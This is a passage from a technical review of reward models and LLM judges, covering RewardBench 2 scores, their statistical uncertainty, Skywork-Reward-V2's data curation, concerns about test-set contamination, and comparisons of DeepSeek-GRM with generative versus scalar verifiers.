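| LMUnit, Llama-3.1-70B | Trained generative | 84.6 | 48.8 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | 82.7 | 41.9 | 83.7 |
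| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | Scalar | 81.3 | 41.9 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | Scalar | 74.3 | 44.4 | 76.4 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 74.1 | 41.9 | 86.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 73.3 | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted judge | 67.4 | 57.5 | 80.9 |

The ranking changes a lot between the first two columns. Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind Claude Opus 4 on facts but 20 points ahead of it on constraints. Claude Opus 4 beats the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 9 points on facts but loses to it by 12.5 on constraints. No type of scorer leads in both columns. LMUnit-72B has the highest Factuality score in the published results, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, has the highest Precise IF score, 66.3 percent.

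The constraint scores also overstate how often a scorer recognises the right response, because random guessing earns 25 percent. If a scorer recognises the right response on a share k of prompts and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 41.9 percent gives a k of about 0.23, so under this simple assumption Claude Opus 4 and the two 70B scalar models recognised the compliant response less than a quarter of the time. The same formula gives 0.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on constraints and 0.83 for LMUnit-72B on facts.

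Malik and colleagues also trained scalar models of different sizes on the same data, which tests the effect of parameter count more cleanly than comparing products from different companies. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the Llama-based model's Factuality score from 74.3 to 81.3 percent, but its Precise IF score fell from 44.4 to 41.9 percent. In a second pair, built on Tulu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute, Factuality rose from 73.3 to 80.8 percent and Precise IF fell from 38.8 to 36.9 percent. The larger models seem to know more but to be no better at checking for emojis or forbidden letters.

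RewardBench 2 gave the prompted judges an advantage by testing each one in two ways, with separate ratings and with a single pick from all four responses, and publishing the better result. A judge that gave its top rating to both the correct response and one other got half a point, with smaller fractions for three-way and four-way ties.

### Which gaps are too small to count

With 160 prompts, a score depends noticeably on which prompts are in the set. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.037 for the Skywork model's accuracy of 0.663. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, either way, so the model's true accuracy on prompts like these could be between 59 and 74 percent.

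The gap between two scores is even less certain, because both contain error. If the scores are treated as independent, a gap has to exceed 10 or 11 points to be reliable. The Precise IF results therefore don't establish that the Skywork model is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it leads by 4.4 points, or that Gemini is better than LMUnit-72B, which it leads by 7.5. Gemini's 20-point lead over Claude Opus 4 and the 70B scalar models is well above the threshold, and LMUnit-72B's 12.5-point lead over the same models is just above it.

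All the scorers faced the same prompts, so a paired comparison could detect smaller differences. Even so, it is unlikely to show that the Skywork model's lead over Gemini, 106 correct answers to 99, is significant. A seven-prompt lead would be significant only if there were no more than about a dozen prompts on which one scorer succeeded and the other failed, and two such different systems probably disagree far more often than that.

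The Factuality scores are more precise, each with a margin of error of 3 or 4 points. LMUnit-72B is clearly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its 4.5-point lead over Claude Opus 4 is borderline. The 1.4-point gap between Claude Opus 4 and the 70B scalar model is too small to show which is better.

### Problems with the Factuality labels

Precise IF labels depend on the checking code being correct, but anyone can read and rerun that code. The Factuality labels depend on the judgements of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a false claim that both accepted was labelled accurate. Dropping prompts where the two disagreed made the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also removed many of the hardest cases. A high Factuality score therefore shows that a scorer agrees with these two models about errors both could recognise, but it is weaker evidence that the scorer can judge obscure facts.

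Labels like these could favour scorers that resemble the labellers, and the team's training runs give some reason to worry. They trained scalar models from five starting models, using either the 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o or a mix of 80,000 comparisons that the Skywork developers had selected from existing datasets. For all five starting models, the GPT-4o data gave the higher Factuality score, by 8.5 to 12.9 points. On Precise IF, where code supplied the labels, it gave a higher score once, a lower score three times and the same score once.

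This pattern would be expected if the models had partly learned to imitate GPT-4o, which had also sorted the test responses. However, the GPT-4o dataset was more than three times as large and had different contents, so the models may instead have learned more about factual accuracy from it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to relabel the Factuality responses by checking them against outside sources.

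Helping to label the test, however, evidently gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet no decisive advantage. It had agreed with the label on every prompt in the final set, so it would have scored close to 100 percent if it had repeated those verdicts. It scored 73.3, below the Llama-based 8B scalar model. The low score also suggests that its verdicts depend heavily on the wording of the request, so a scorer's result here reflects its prompt as well as its knowledge. During labelling, Claude had to find the most accurate response, while in the test it had to rate responses or pick the best one.

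The deliberate errors make the domain easier. Malik and colleagues built versions in which the wrong responses were all natural, all produced with the error-inducing system prompt, or a mix of both. Reward models did worst when all the errors were natural. The team kept the mix, in a ratio of 269 prompted to 213 natural, because an all-natural set would have been too small. The choice hardly affects the ranking of models, since scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. But a scorer will probably catch natural errors less often than its published score suggests. The same caution applies to the chat part of RM-Bench, where GPT-4o inserted the errors on request.

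### The Ties domain and the size of score differences

The sixth domain, Ties, is named for questions with several equally good answers, not for tied ratings from judges. Its 102 prompts include "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and countless wrong ones. The domain's score is a weighted combination of two criteria. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring right answers.

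Suppose a scalar model gives red 3.0, green 2.6, indigo 1.2 and brown 0.9. It meets the first condition because brown scores lowest, but fails the second because indigo leads brown by only 0.3 while red leads indigo by 1.8.

This does no harm in best-of-N, where the user gets "red", a correct answer. It matters more in reinforcement learning. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, here 1.925, which leaves red at about +1.1, green at +0.7, indigo at −0.7 and brown at −1.0. Training would push the policy away from the correct answer indigo almost as strongly as from the incorrect brown, and the policy would learn to answer "red" every time.

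The usual training of a scalar model doesn't prevent this. In each preference pair, one answer is labelled the winner, and the Bradley–Terry loss always falls when the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. Standard pairs cannot record that two answers are equally good, so a dataset in which annotators had to choose between "red" and "indigo" would teach the model that the two differ in quality. A judge rating from 1 to 10 can avoid this more easily, because it can give every colour of the rainbow a 10 and every other colour a 1.

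Even so, some scalar models do well on Ties. The 70B Llama model scored 88.3 percent, higher than Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Size helped. The 8B version scored 76.4, and the smaller and larger Tulu models scored 60.6 and 83.1. Training data mattered at least as much. A 7B model built on Qwen 2.5 scored 62.4 when trained on the GPT-4o comparisons, 56.0 on the Skywork mix, and 87.6 on both together. Accuracy and sensible margins are partly separate skills, as the Skywork model with the best Precise IF score got 81.2 on Ties, about 9 points less than either version of LMUnit.

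### Whether the scores predict best-of-N results

A benchmark of this kind is useful only if its scores predict how well reward models select responses in real tasks. RewardBench 2 tested this on prompts from seven other evaluations, which covered mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), coding (HumanEval+), reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2), checkable instructions (IFEval) and short factual questions (PopQA). Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak chat model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest, and the paper measured the quality of those selections.

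A model's average on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with its average across the seven evaluations. Of the six domains, Factuality was the best predictor. Malik and colleagues find this encouraging, since recognising false statements is useful in almost any task.

The correlation was weaker for IFEval and PopQA, the two evaluations closest to hard constraints and factual accuracy. RewardBench 2 suggests that these tasks may depend on more specialised skills, because results on them also correlate less with results on the other five. That seems reasonable, but it means the 0.87 correlation comes largely from mathematics, code, reasoning and chat, so it is weak support for choosing a scorer to enforce word limits.

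The correlation also depends on the range of models compared. The paper lists individual best-of-N averages for 17 of the reward models the team trained, including three very poor ones from experiments with deliberately reversed preference labels. The correlation between these averages and RewardBench 2 scores works out at 0.92 across all 17 models, but drops to 0.66 without the three poor ones. Two models that scored 66.7 and 65.6 on the benchmark averaged 50.0 and 49.2 in best-of-N, while one that scored 60.0 averaged 53.6. So RewardBench 2 reliably separates bad reward models from good ones, but a difference of a few points between two good ones doesn't predict much about their best-of-N performance.

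The team deliberately chose a weak chat model because, when they tried stronger ones, more of the 16 responses were correct, which left the reward models less to choose between. A better scorer could therefore help less in an application with a strong model than these results imply. The benchmark predicted performance much less accurately when the team used the reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO, an older relative of GRPO.

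### The leaderboard and results from 2026

The published ranking dates from mid-2025, so it is too old to show which scorer is best in late 2026. The leaders by average score across all six domains are the Skywork 8B model at 84.1, the two versions of LMUnit at 82.1 and 80.5, Databricks' PGRM at 80.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. PGRM joined Ai2's public leaderboard, *reward-bench*, around August 2025. The newest prompted judges among the published leaders are Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

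Researchers still use Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2. A Stanford database has item-by-item results on it for 188 models and lists it as not yet saturated. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) used it as one of five evaluations.

In *Beyond Rubrics* (June 2026), Yue, Wu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge. With an ordinary prompt it scored 69.1 percent on Factuality and 45.0 on Precise IF, no better than several judges from a year earlier. They then used 100 labelled cases from each domain to improve its instructions, without changing its weights. A language model used the judge's attempts on those cases to draft several judging procedures, kept the ones that scored best and added more specific principles. On the remaining cases, the judge's score rose to 84.4 percent on Factuality and 76.1 on Precise IF.

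Only 60 Precise IF prompts remained for testing, so the 76.1 has a margin of error of about 11 points. The 31-point improvement is still far too large to be chance, but part of it may come from learning the benchmark's rules. In Precise IF, the response that meets the added constraint is always the right one, so an instruction to check only that constraint would fit the labels perfectly. The Safety score also rose, from 68.0 to 96.4, which looks more like learning the benchmark's rules on when to refuse than a sudden gain in judgment. If a developer's application has equally clear rules, 100 labelled examples may be enough to teach them to a judge.

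Yue and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write a new list of criteria for each question before judging. These lists raised Precise IF scores by 8 to 12 points and lowered Factuality scores by 2 to 4 for all three general models they tried as judges. Each change is within sampling error, but the shared direction makes sense because a list of criteria can remind a judge to check constraints, such as the use of an emoji, but doesn't supply facts, such as the number of innings in a Test match.

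*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge resources as well as criteria. For each question, the judge retrieves the resources that apply, which can include reference answers for checking facts and a Python sandbox for running checks as code.

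## Skywork-Reward-V2: eight small scalar models trained on 26 million comparisons

The scalar model that leads RewardBench 2's published ranking has only 8 billion parameters. It is one of eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, trained for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Skywork AI released the models in July 2025, and a revised paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. The architecture and Bradley–Terry loss are standard, so the results mostly test whether better training data can make up for a small model.

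The team had some reason to expect that it could. A year earlier, *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) had trained Llama-3.1-8B on each of three preference datasets and tested it on the first RewardBench. The model scored 86.9 percent with an existing set of 700,000 pairs, 91.8 with a different set of 378,000, and 92.5 with 80,000 pairs selected from those 378,000. None of the seven alternatives to the Bradley–Terry loss that the paper tested beat it on average.

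### How the team prepared the data

The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources for the new models. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99 percent of the pairs, and the existing labels varied in quality. The team cleaned the labels in two stages.

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs. A language model wrote notes on each pair, giving the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to decide between the two responses. For the Moon question, the notes might list a correct cause and a 20-word limit as requirements. Human annotators then checked the notes and chose the better response. They had to use a search engine to check facts, and for code they had a language model run the program. They could also consult chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves.

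People could label only a small share of the pairs this way, so the team used their labels to guide language models through eight rounds of three steps:

1. Train a scalar model on the labels from language models and test it on the human labels.
2. For each human-labelled pair, retrieve similar pairs from the unchecked pool. A pair that the scalar model gets wrong brings in eight. If the model gives the right answer a probability p above 0.5, the number is 8(1 − p), rounded up, so p = 0.6 brings in four pairs and p = 0.9 brings in one.
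3. Show several language models each new pair together with up to eight similar human-labelled examples, and combine their votes into a label.

The second stage filtered the remaining 39 million or so pairs without human reviewers. The team used the best scalar model from the first stage and a "gold" model trained only on human-verified pairs. When the best model's choice differed from a pair's original label, language models judged the pair again. The team kept a pair if its original label matched the choice of the gold model and that of either the best model or the language models. This left 26 million pairs, which the team used to train seven of the eight models. The eighth, an experimental version called 40M, was also trained on the 14 million discarded pairs with their labels reversed. People who checked random samples agreed with 86 percent of the decisions to keep a label and 92 percent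 of the decisions to reverse one.

### Which steps mattered

The team tested the method on an earlier, 16-million-pair version of the data. The figures below are average scores on six benchmarks, which don't include RewardBench 2.

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds of stage one |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by a reward model and language models, no human labels | 71.0 | 74.2 |
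| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding more data with the original labels barely helped, and another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not improve on the starting model. With curation, 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8B model to beat the 70B INF-ORM, previously the best open reward model, on the average of the six benchmarks.

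One experiment measured each step of the first round separately. Filtering with language models alone added 0.1 point, and showing them similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9. Human curation added 2.3 points over the starting model. In a separate experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. Giving annotators the notes as well raised the gain to 1.1, and the full protocol, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 3.2. The annotators labelled a different set of pairs each time, and models trained on the three sets before annotation differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real.

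Most of the benefit of human curation, which Liu and colleagues conclude is crucial, came from giving people instructions and a way to check the answers. When annotators without language-model tools relabelled objective pairs, they agreed with the team's human labels 81 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for language models guided by human examples. These figures measure agreement with the team's own protocol, and some of its labels may be wrong.

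Other work supports the same conclusion. *RLBFF* (2025), which trained reward models to judge responses against a stated principle, kept only principles on which human annotators agreed. A 70B model trained on the resulting 33,000 samples scored 76.3 percent on JudgeBench, compared with 72.3 percent when a looser filter kept 95,000. An even stricter filter left 11,000 samples and the score was 73.7 percent, so quantity still mattered. *RLTHF* matched full human annotation on two older datasets with 6 to 7 percent of the human work by sending people the cases that a language model had probably mislabelled.

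### Separating size from data

The next table gives RewardBench 2 scores. The 2024 model has the same base model as the last two rows.

| Model | Training pairs | Factuality | Precise IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26 million | 58.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26 million | 65.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26 million | 77.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 79.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 version | 80,000 | 69.9 | 42.5 |
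| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 million | 84.6 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 40M version | 40 million | 87.9 | 67.8 |

Larger models were clearly better at selecting factual answers. Within the Qwen3 series, built on Alibaba's open models, Factuality rose by 21.6 points from the smallest model to the largest. Precise IF rose by 9.1 points, which is within sampling error for 160 prompts. The paper highlights that its 1.7B model beats the 70B INF-ORM on average across seven benchmarks, but it scores 8 points lower than INF-ORM on Factuality.

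Comparing the two Llama models trained on 80,000 and 26 million pairs isolates the effect of the data fairly well, although the training settings also changed. The model trained on more pairs scored 14.7 points higher on Factuality and 23.7 points higher on Precise IF, far larger gains than Malik and colleagues got by going from 8 to 70 billion parameters.

The training data can't explain everything either. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama models learned from the same 26 million pairs, yet the Llama model scores 17 points higher on Precise IF. The difference must come from the base model or from how well the data suits it. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models built on different versions of a base model, even within one family, have different abilities. If the reward models that filtered the data were built on Llama, they may have kept pairs that suit Llama, but this is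 speculation. Precise IF also adds only one constraint to each prompt, and the Llama model is much weaker at ranking responses to instructions with several constraints.

On RM-Bench, the two new 8B models showed less style bias than INF-ORM. These scores cover all four of the benchmark's domains, while the Tsinghua table covered only chat. INF-ORM scored 80.0 percent when the two answers shared a style and 54.0 percent when the wrong answer had a more elaborate style. The paper's text lists this gap as 36 points, but the scores in its table differ by 26. The gap was 15.6 points for the new Qwen3-8B model and 8.5 for the new Llama-3.1-8B model.

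Using a larger model did not reduce this bias when the data stayed the same. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a 9B Gemma 2 model trained on Skywork's old 80,000 pairs averaged 66.9 percent on RM-Bench and fell from 70.6 to 42.4 when style favoured the wrong answer. Skywork's 27B Gemma 2 model, trained on the same pairs, averaged 67.6 and fell from 71.9 to 42.1. When the Skywork team trained the 9B model on the new data, it averaged 86.1. But RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, and *Reward Auditor* warns that a reward model can do well on clean test data and still falter on prompts with typos or irrelevant details.

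### Comparison with reasoning judges

On JudgeBench, the new Llama model did best on knowledge questions, while reasoning judges kept a clear lead on reasoning and code.

| Scorer | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 26 million pairs | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 26 million pairs | 70.1 | 67.3 | 82.1 | 73.8 |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
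| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |

The split makes sense because writing out an analysis helps more with a logic puzzle or a program than with a fact the model doesn't know. RLBFF found the same pattern with its own models. A 70B model that answered with a single token scored 74.0 percent on knowledge and 74.5 on reasoning, while a 32B model that wrote out its reasoning first scored 74.6 and 85.7.

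The scalar model's lead on knowledge is less secure than it looks. JudgeBench penalizes verdicts that change with the order of the answers, which affects only the judges. Under the Tsinghua team's more lenient scoring, DeepSeek-R1 came within about two points of the scalar model. The 9-point lead over o3-mini (high) is a difference of 14 pairs out of 154. If the two scores are treated as independent, that lead is just inside the margin of error, while the 14-point deficit on reasoning is outside it.

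The Skywork team also tested a judge that combined the votes of the language models that had labelled its data. This panel of much larger models averaged 86.0 percent across seven benchmarks, almost the same as the 8B Llama model's 85.8. The panel did much better on JudgeBench (87.8 to 80.0), where answers are objectively right or wrong and hard to work out, but worse on RM-Bench (89.0 to 92.8).

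### Could the scores reflect overlap with the test sets?

The 8B model scored so high for its size that Zhilin Wang (2025) soon asked, in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, whether test material had leaked into the training data. Wang, who has developed competing reward models, noted that most of the benchmarks had been public since October 2024 and that Skywork had not released its data.

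The knowledge questions in JudgeBench end with an instruction to write the chosen answer letter five times, as in KKKKK. As an indirect test, Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters but left the answers in place. This shouldn't change which response is right.

| Model | Original questions | Instruction removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 40M version | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
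| Llama-3.1-8B, 26 million pairs | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 26 million pairs | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024, first version | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024, second version | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The 40M version lost 21 of the 154 pairs and ended up slightly below the 26-million-pair model, so its advantage on these questions depended on their peculiar format. The 26-million-pair model lost no more than the 2024 models did and stayed at least 16 points ahead of them, which means most of its improvement did not come from the format.

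A dependence on format doesn't prove that the test questions were in the training data. The team had removed any pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. The five-letter instruction is longer than that, so the filter should have caught exact copies. It could have missed paraphrases, a known weakness of string matching that *BAITBENCH* (2026) also describes. The revised paper reports a stricter check, in which a language model reviewed matches as short as five words in prompts and responses. The check found no real contamination, but outsiders can't repeat it without the data.

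RewardBench 2 helps check whether the extra 14 million pairs raised scores mainly by leaking older test questions, because it came out only a month before the models and mostly uses unpublished prompts. If they had, the 40M version should have gained less on RewardBench 2 than on older benchmarks. It gained 2.4 points over the 26-million-pair model, within the range of 1.4 to 3.8 points it gained on the six older benchmarks. Overlap between training and test prompts also does not always raise scores. When the team removed about 5,000 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench from its 2024 data, the retrained 8B model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 percent.

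The evidence doesn't show how much of the 40M version's performance comes from overlap, but there is enough doubt to prefer the 26-million-pair model, both for use and as evidence about scalar models in general.

### Results in reinforcement learning

Wang also objected that the original paper never used the reward models to train a language model. The revised version does. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B as the policy and averaged its scores on four chat evaluations (ArenaHard v1 and v2, MT-Bench and WildBench). Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, gave an average of 33.2. Reinforcement learning gave 31.6 with the 2024 8B reward model, 34.4 with the 2024 27B model, 38.2 with the new Qwen3-4B model and 40.9 with the new Llama-3.1-8B model. The four reward models ranked in the same order when the policy was Qwen2.5-7B.

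A 4B reward model trained on better data thus improved the policy more than a 27B one trained on the old data. The test somewhat favoured the new models because the policies' training prompts came from the same pool as the models' preference pairs. The four evaluations measure general chat quality, so the result is weak evidence of whether the policies made fewer factual errors or kept to word limits.

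### Where the cost went

A scalar model is cheap to run because the expensive checking happens before anyone uses it. Liu and colleagues report that fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 per label. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels and $8,000 to $80,000, not counting unpaid work by some of the paper's authors. The automatic stage may have cost more. At one cent per pair, the rate assumed in the paper's budgeting example, 39 million pairs would cost about $390,000. These figures exclude the cost of training, which used 64 H800 GPUs.

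Skywork paid these costs once, and developers who download the model pay only to run it. RLBFF reports that its scalar models take under 0.1 seconds per judgment, while generative ones take over 10 seconds. Reinforcement learning can need millions of scores, so that difference can easily justify an expensive dataset.

The reward model can't repeat the checks that annotators made when they labeled its training data. If an annotator looked up the cause of lunar phases in 2025, the model learned something from that label, but the label doesn't help it judge a fact that changed in 2026 or a claim unlike any in its training pairs. Training on checked labels is therefore most worthwhile for a general assistant that gets similar questions repeatedly, and least worthwhile for a few thousand judgments about recent events or a company's private documents.

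## Scalar and generative models trained from the same base

Skywork's 8B models show how much good data can improve a scalar model. Their JudgeBench results can't isolate the effect of writing out a judgment, though, because the reasoning judges they competed with had different base models, different training and often far more parameters. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer because the scalar and generative models in each started from the same base model.

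### How DeepSeek trained a model to write its own principles

In April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared three kinds of reward model built on Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. The first was an ordinary scalar model. The second was a pairwise model, which reads two responses together and outputs a number for their relative quality. The third, DeepSeek-GRM, is a trained generative reward model. It reads a question and one or more responses, writes principles for judging them, criticises each response under those principles, and scores each from 1 to 10. For the Moon question, its principles might be that the answer must give the true cause of the phases and stay within 20 words.

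DeepSeek found that letting GPT-4o write its own principles barely improved its judgments, while principles filtered for quality did help. Later models may need less help writing useful principles. In *CE-RM* (2026), Qwen3-Max, with no training for the task, scored higher on all three reward-model benchmarks when it wrote explicit criteria before scoring.

DeepSeek's training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT), has two stages:

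1. A larger DeepSeek model writes several judgments for each labelled question. The developers discard the judgments whose scores contradict the label, along with questions that the larger model always gets right, since these are too easy to teach much. They fine-tune Gemma on the rest, mixed with general instruction data.
2. The fine-tuned model then judges questions itself and learns by reinforcement learning with GRPO. A judgment earns +1 if the response labelled best gets the highest score, and −1 otherwise.

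The second stage does not grade the principles, so a model can be rewarded for a poor principle if its verdict happens to be correct. Other generative models can be rewarded for poor critiques in the same way.

DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same responses many times, with different principles each time, and add up the scores. Suppose four judgments give Moon answer A scores of 8, 9, 8 and 4, and the overlong answer C scores of 8, 6, 7 and 10. C wins by 31 to 29 because DeepSeek-GRM overlooked the word limit in the last judgment. To catch such errors, DeepSeek trained a meta reward model, a scalar model that predicts whether a written judgment's verdict is correct. Only the judgments it rates highly count towards the total. Without the last judgment, A would win by 25 to 21.

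### Where the scalar model stayed ahead

DeepSeek tested the models on four benchmarks. One was the original 2024 version of RewardBench. PPE Preference measures agreement with people's votes between chatbot answers, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. PPE Correctness uses responses whose correctness can be objectively checked. Its tasks come from two sets of knowledge and science questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics, code, and the checkable instructions of IFEval.

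| Scorer built on Gemma-2-27B | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Pairwise | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments and meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

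DeepSeek-GRM has the best average, mainly because it leads the scalar model by 11 points on RMB. But on PPE Correctness, the benchmark closest to factual answers and hard constraints, the scalar model leads by 6.9 points, and it still leads by 3.5 when DeepSeek-GRM makes 32 judgments and filters them. PPE Correctness gives mathematics and code as much weight as knowledge and constraints, so its average doesn't measure knowledge or constraints separately. Still, the result shows that writing a judgment doesn't always make a model better at recognising correct answers.

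The comparison was also not fully equal, because only the generative model was trained on a larger model's judgments and about a million general instruction examples. DeepSeek gave its baselines all the training data they could use, but a scalar model can't learn from written critiques.

DeepSeek also argued that generating more judgments can substitute for using a larger model. On RewardBench, 32 judgments from the 27B model roughly matched one from a 671B version, and with the meta reward model, eight judgments beat it. However, the 671B version had only been fine-tuned, while the 27B model had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so part of the 27B model's strength came from extra training. The 671B model also activates only about 37 billion parameters per token, so 32 passes through the 27B model take more compute than one pass through the 671B model.

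The claim looks weakest on PPE Correctness, where going from one judgment to 32 added only 0.6 points, compared with 2.5 on RewardBench. Adding up scores cancels errors that vary between judgments, but if the model believes that Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases, most of its 32 judgments will repeat the mistake. Repeated sampling can still bring out knowledge that a model uses unreliably. The meta reward model added another 2.8 points, so some of the judgments were correct but had been outvoted.

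### Fourteen subjects and four kinds of reward model

The generative model did much better in a study that used questions with answer keys. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained reward models on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 domains, from law and history to physics and engineering. They used 5,750 questions for training and 2,063 for testing. A language model wrote many step-by-step solutions to each question, and the reward model had to pick one with the right final answer.

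The team compared four designs on each base model. An outcome model gives the whole solution a single score. A process model scores every step and combines the results. Either type can be scalar or generative:

- The scalar outcome model learns to predict whether the final answer is correct. Its labels are "correct" and "incorrect" rather than preferences between two responses, so unlike a Bradley–Terry score, its output is a probability that has the same meaning for every question.
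- The scalar process model predicts after each step whether the solution is still correct. Its score for the solution is that of the weakest step.
- The generative outcome model writes a check of the solution and answers "Yes" or "No". Its score is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), averaged over ten separately written checks.
- The generative process model writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first error, and then gives an overall verdict that it turns into a score in the same way.

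The main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as the base for all four reward models. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when each reward model chose among 16 solutions. The majority vote takes the most common final answer, without a reward model.

| Model that wrote the solutions | One solution | Majority vote | Scalar outcome | Scalar process | Generative outcome | Generative process |
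|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The generative outcome model scored highest in every row, beating the scalar outcome model by 2.1 to 5.0 points. With 2,063 questions, a gap between two independent scores has to be nearly 3 points to be reliable, so the two smallest leads would be doubtful on their own. They are more credible because all the models were tested on the same questions, the figures are averages over five training runs, and the order held for all five solution writers. The order also held with two other base models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B.

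For solutions from Llama-3.1-70B, the scalar outcome model did no better than a majority vote. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 72.5 percent with eight solutions to 72.2 percent with 16, while the generative outcome model's rose from 75.4 to 76.0 percent. At least one of the 16 solutions was right on 90.2 percent of the questions, so both models failed to pick a correct solution on many questions that had one.

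Lee and colleagues report that the generative outcome model made gains in all 14 domains and that no other design notably beat it in any of them. They give the results for individual domains only in graphs. They also retrained every model on one domain at a time, which left as few as 81 training questions for history and 110 for computer science. The scalar models lost a lot of accuracy, while the generative models lost little and sometimes improved, which suggests that the generative models draw more on what the base model already knows.

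Results on outside questions were similar. The generative outcome model also led on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and both generative designs clearly beat both scalar ones on medical and legal exam questions. These tests are good evidence of how well a model selects correct final answers, but a solution counts as right even if it contains a false statement along the way. They therefore test factuality more narrowly than RewardBench 2, where an error anywhere in the answer can make it the wrong choice.

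### Why judging every step did worse

Earlier work in mathematics had favoured process models, and Lee and colleagues reproduced that result for scalar models. The advantage disappeared on the 14 domains, and Lee and colleagues attribute this mainly to long solutions and unreliable step labels.

A process model must judge many steps correctly in a row. If it wrongly rejects a correct step 2 percent of the time, it accepts a flawless five-step solution with probability 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90, but a flawless 20-step solution with probability 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. Process models also treat everything after the first error as wrong. In ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark with human-labelled steps, 15.3 percent of the solutions contained a wrong step but still reached the correct answer, and process models did especially badly on these.

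The paper includes a mathematical version of this argument, which shows that for a solution with T steps, the expected squared error in the log of a process model's score is at least (σ² − 2kρ)T. σ² is the average variance of the error per step, k is the number of steps over which errors can be related, and ρ limits how far they can cancel out. The error therefore grows at least in proportion to T, while for outcome models it stays below a constant. But the proof assumes that the variance of an outcome model's error doesn't grow with T, which is a large part of what it is supposed to explain. The proof also multiplies the step scores, while the main experiments used the lowest step score.

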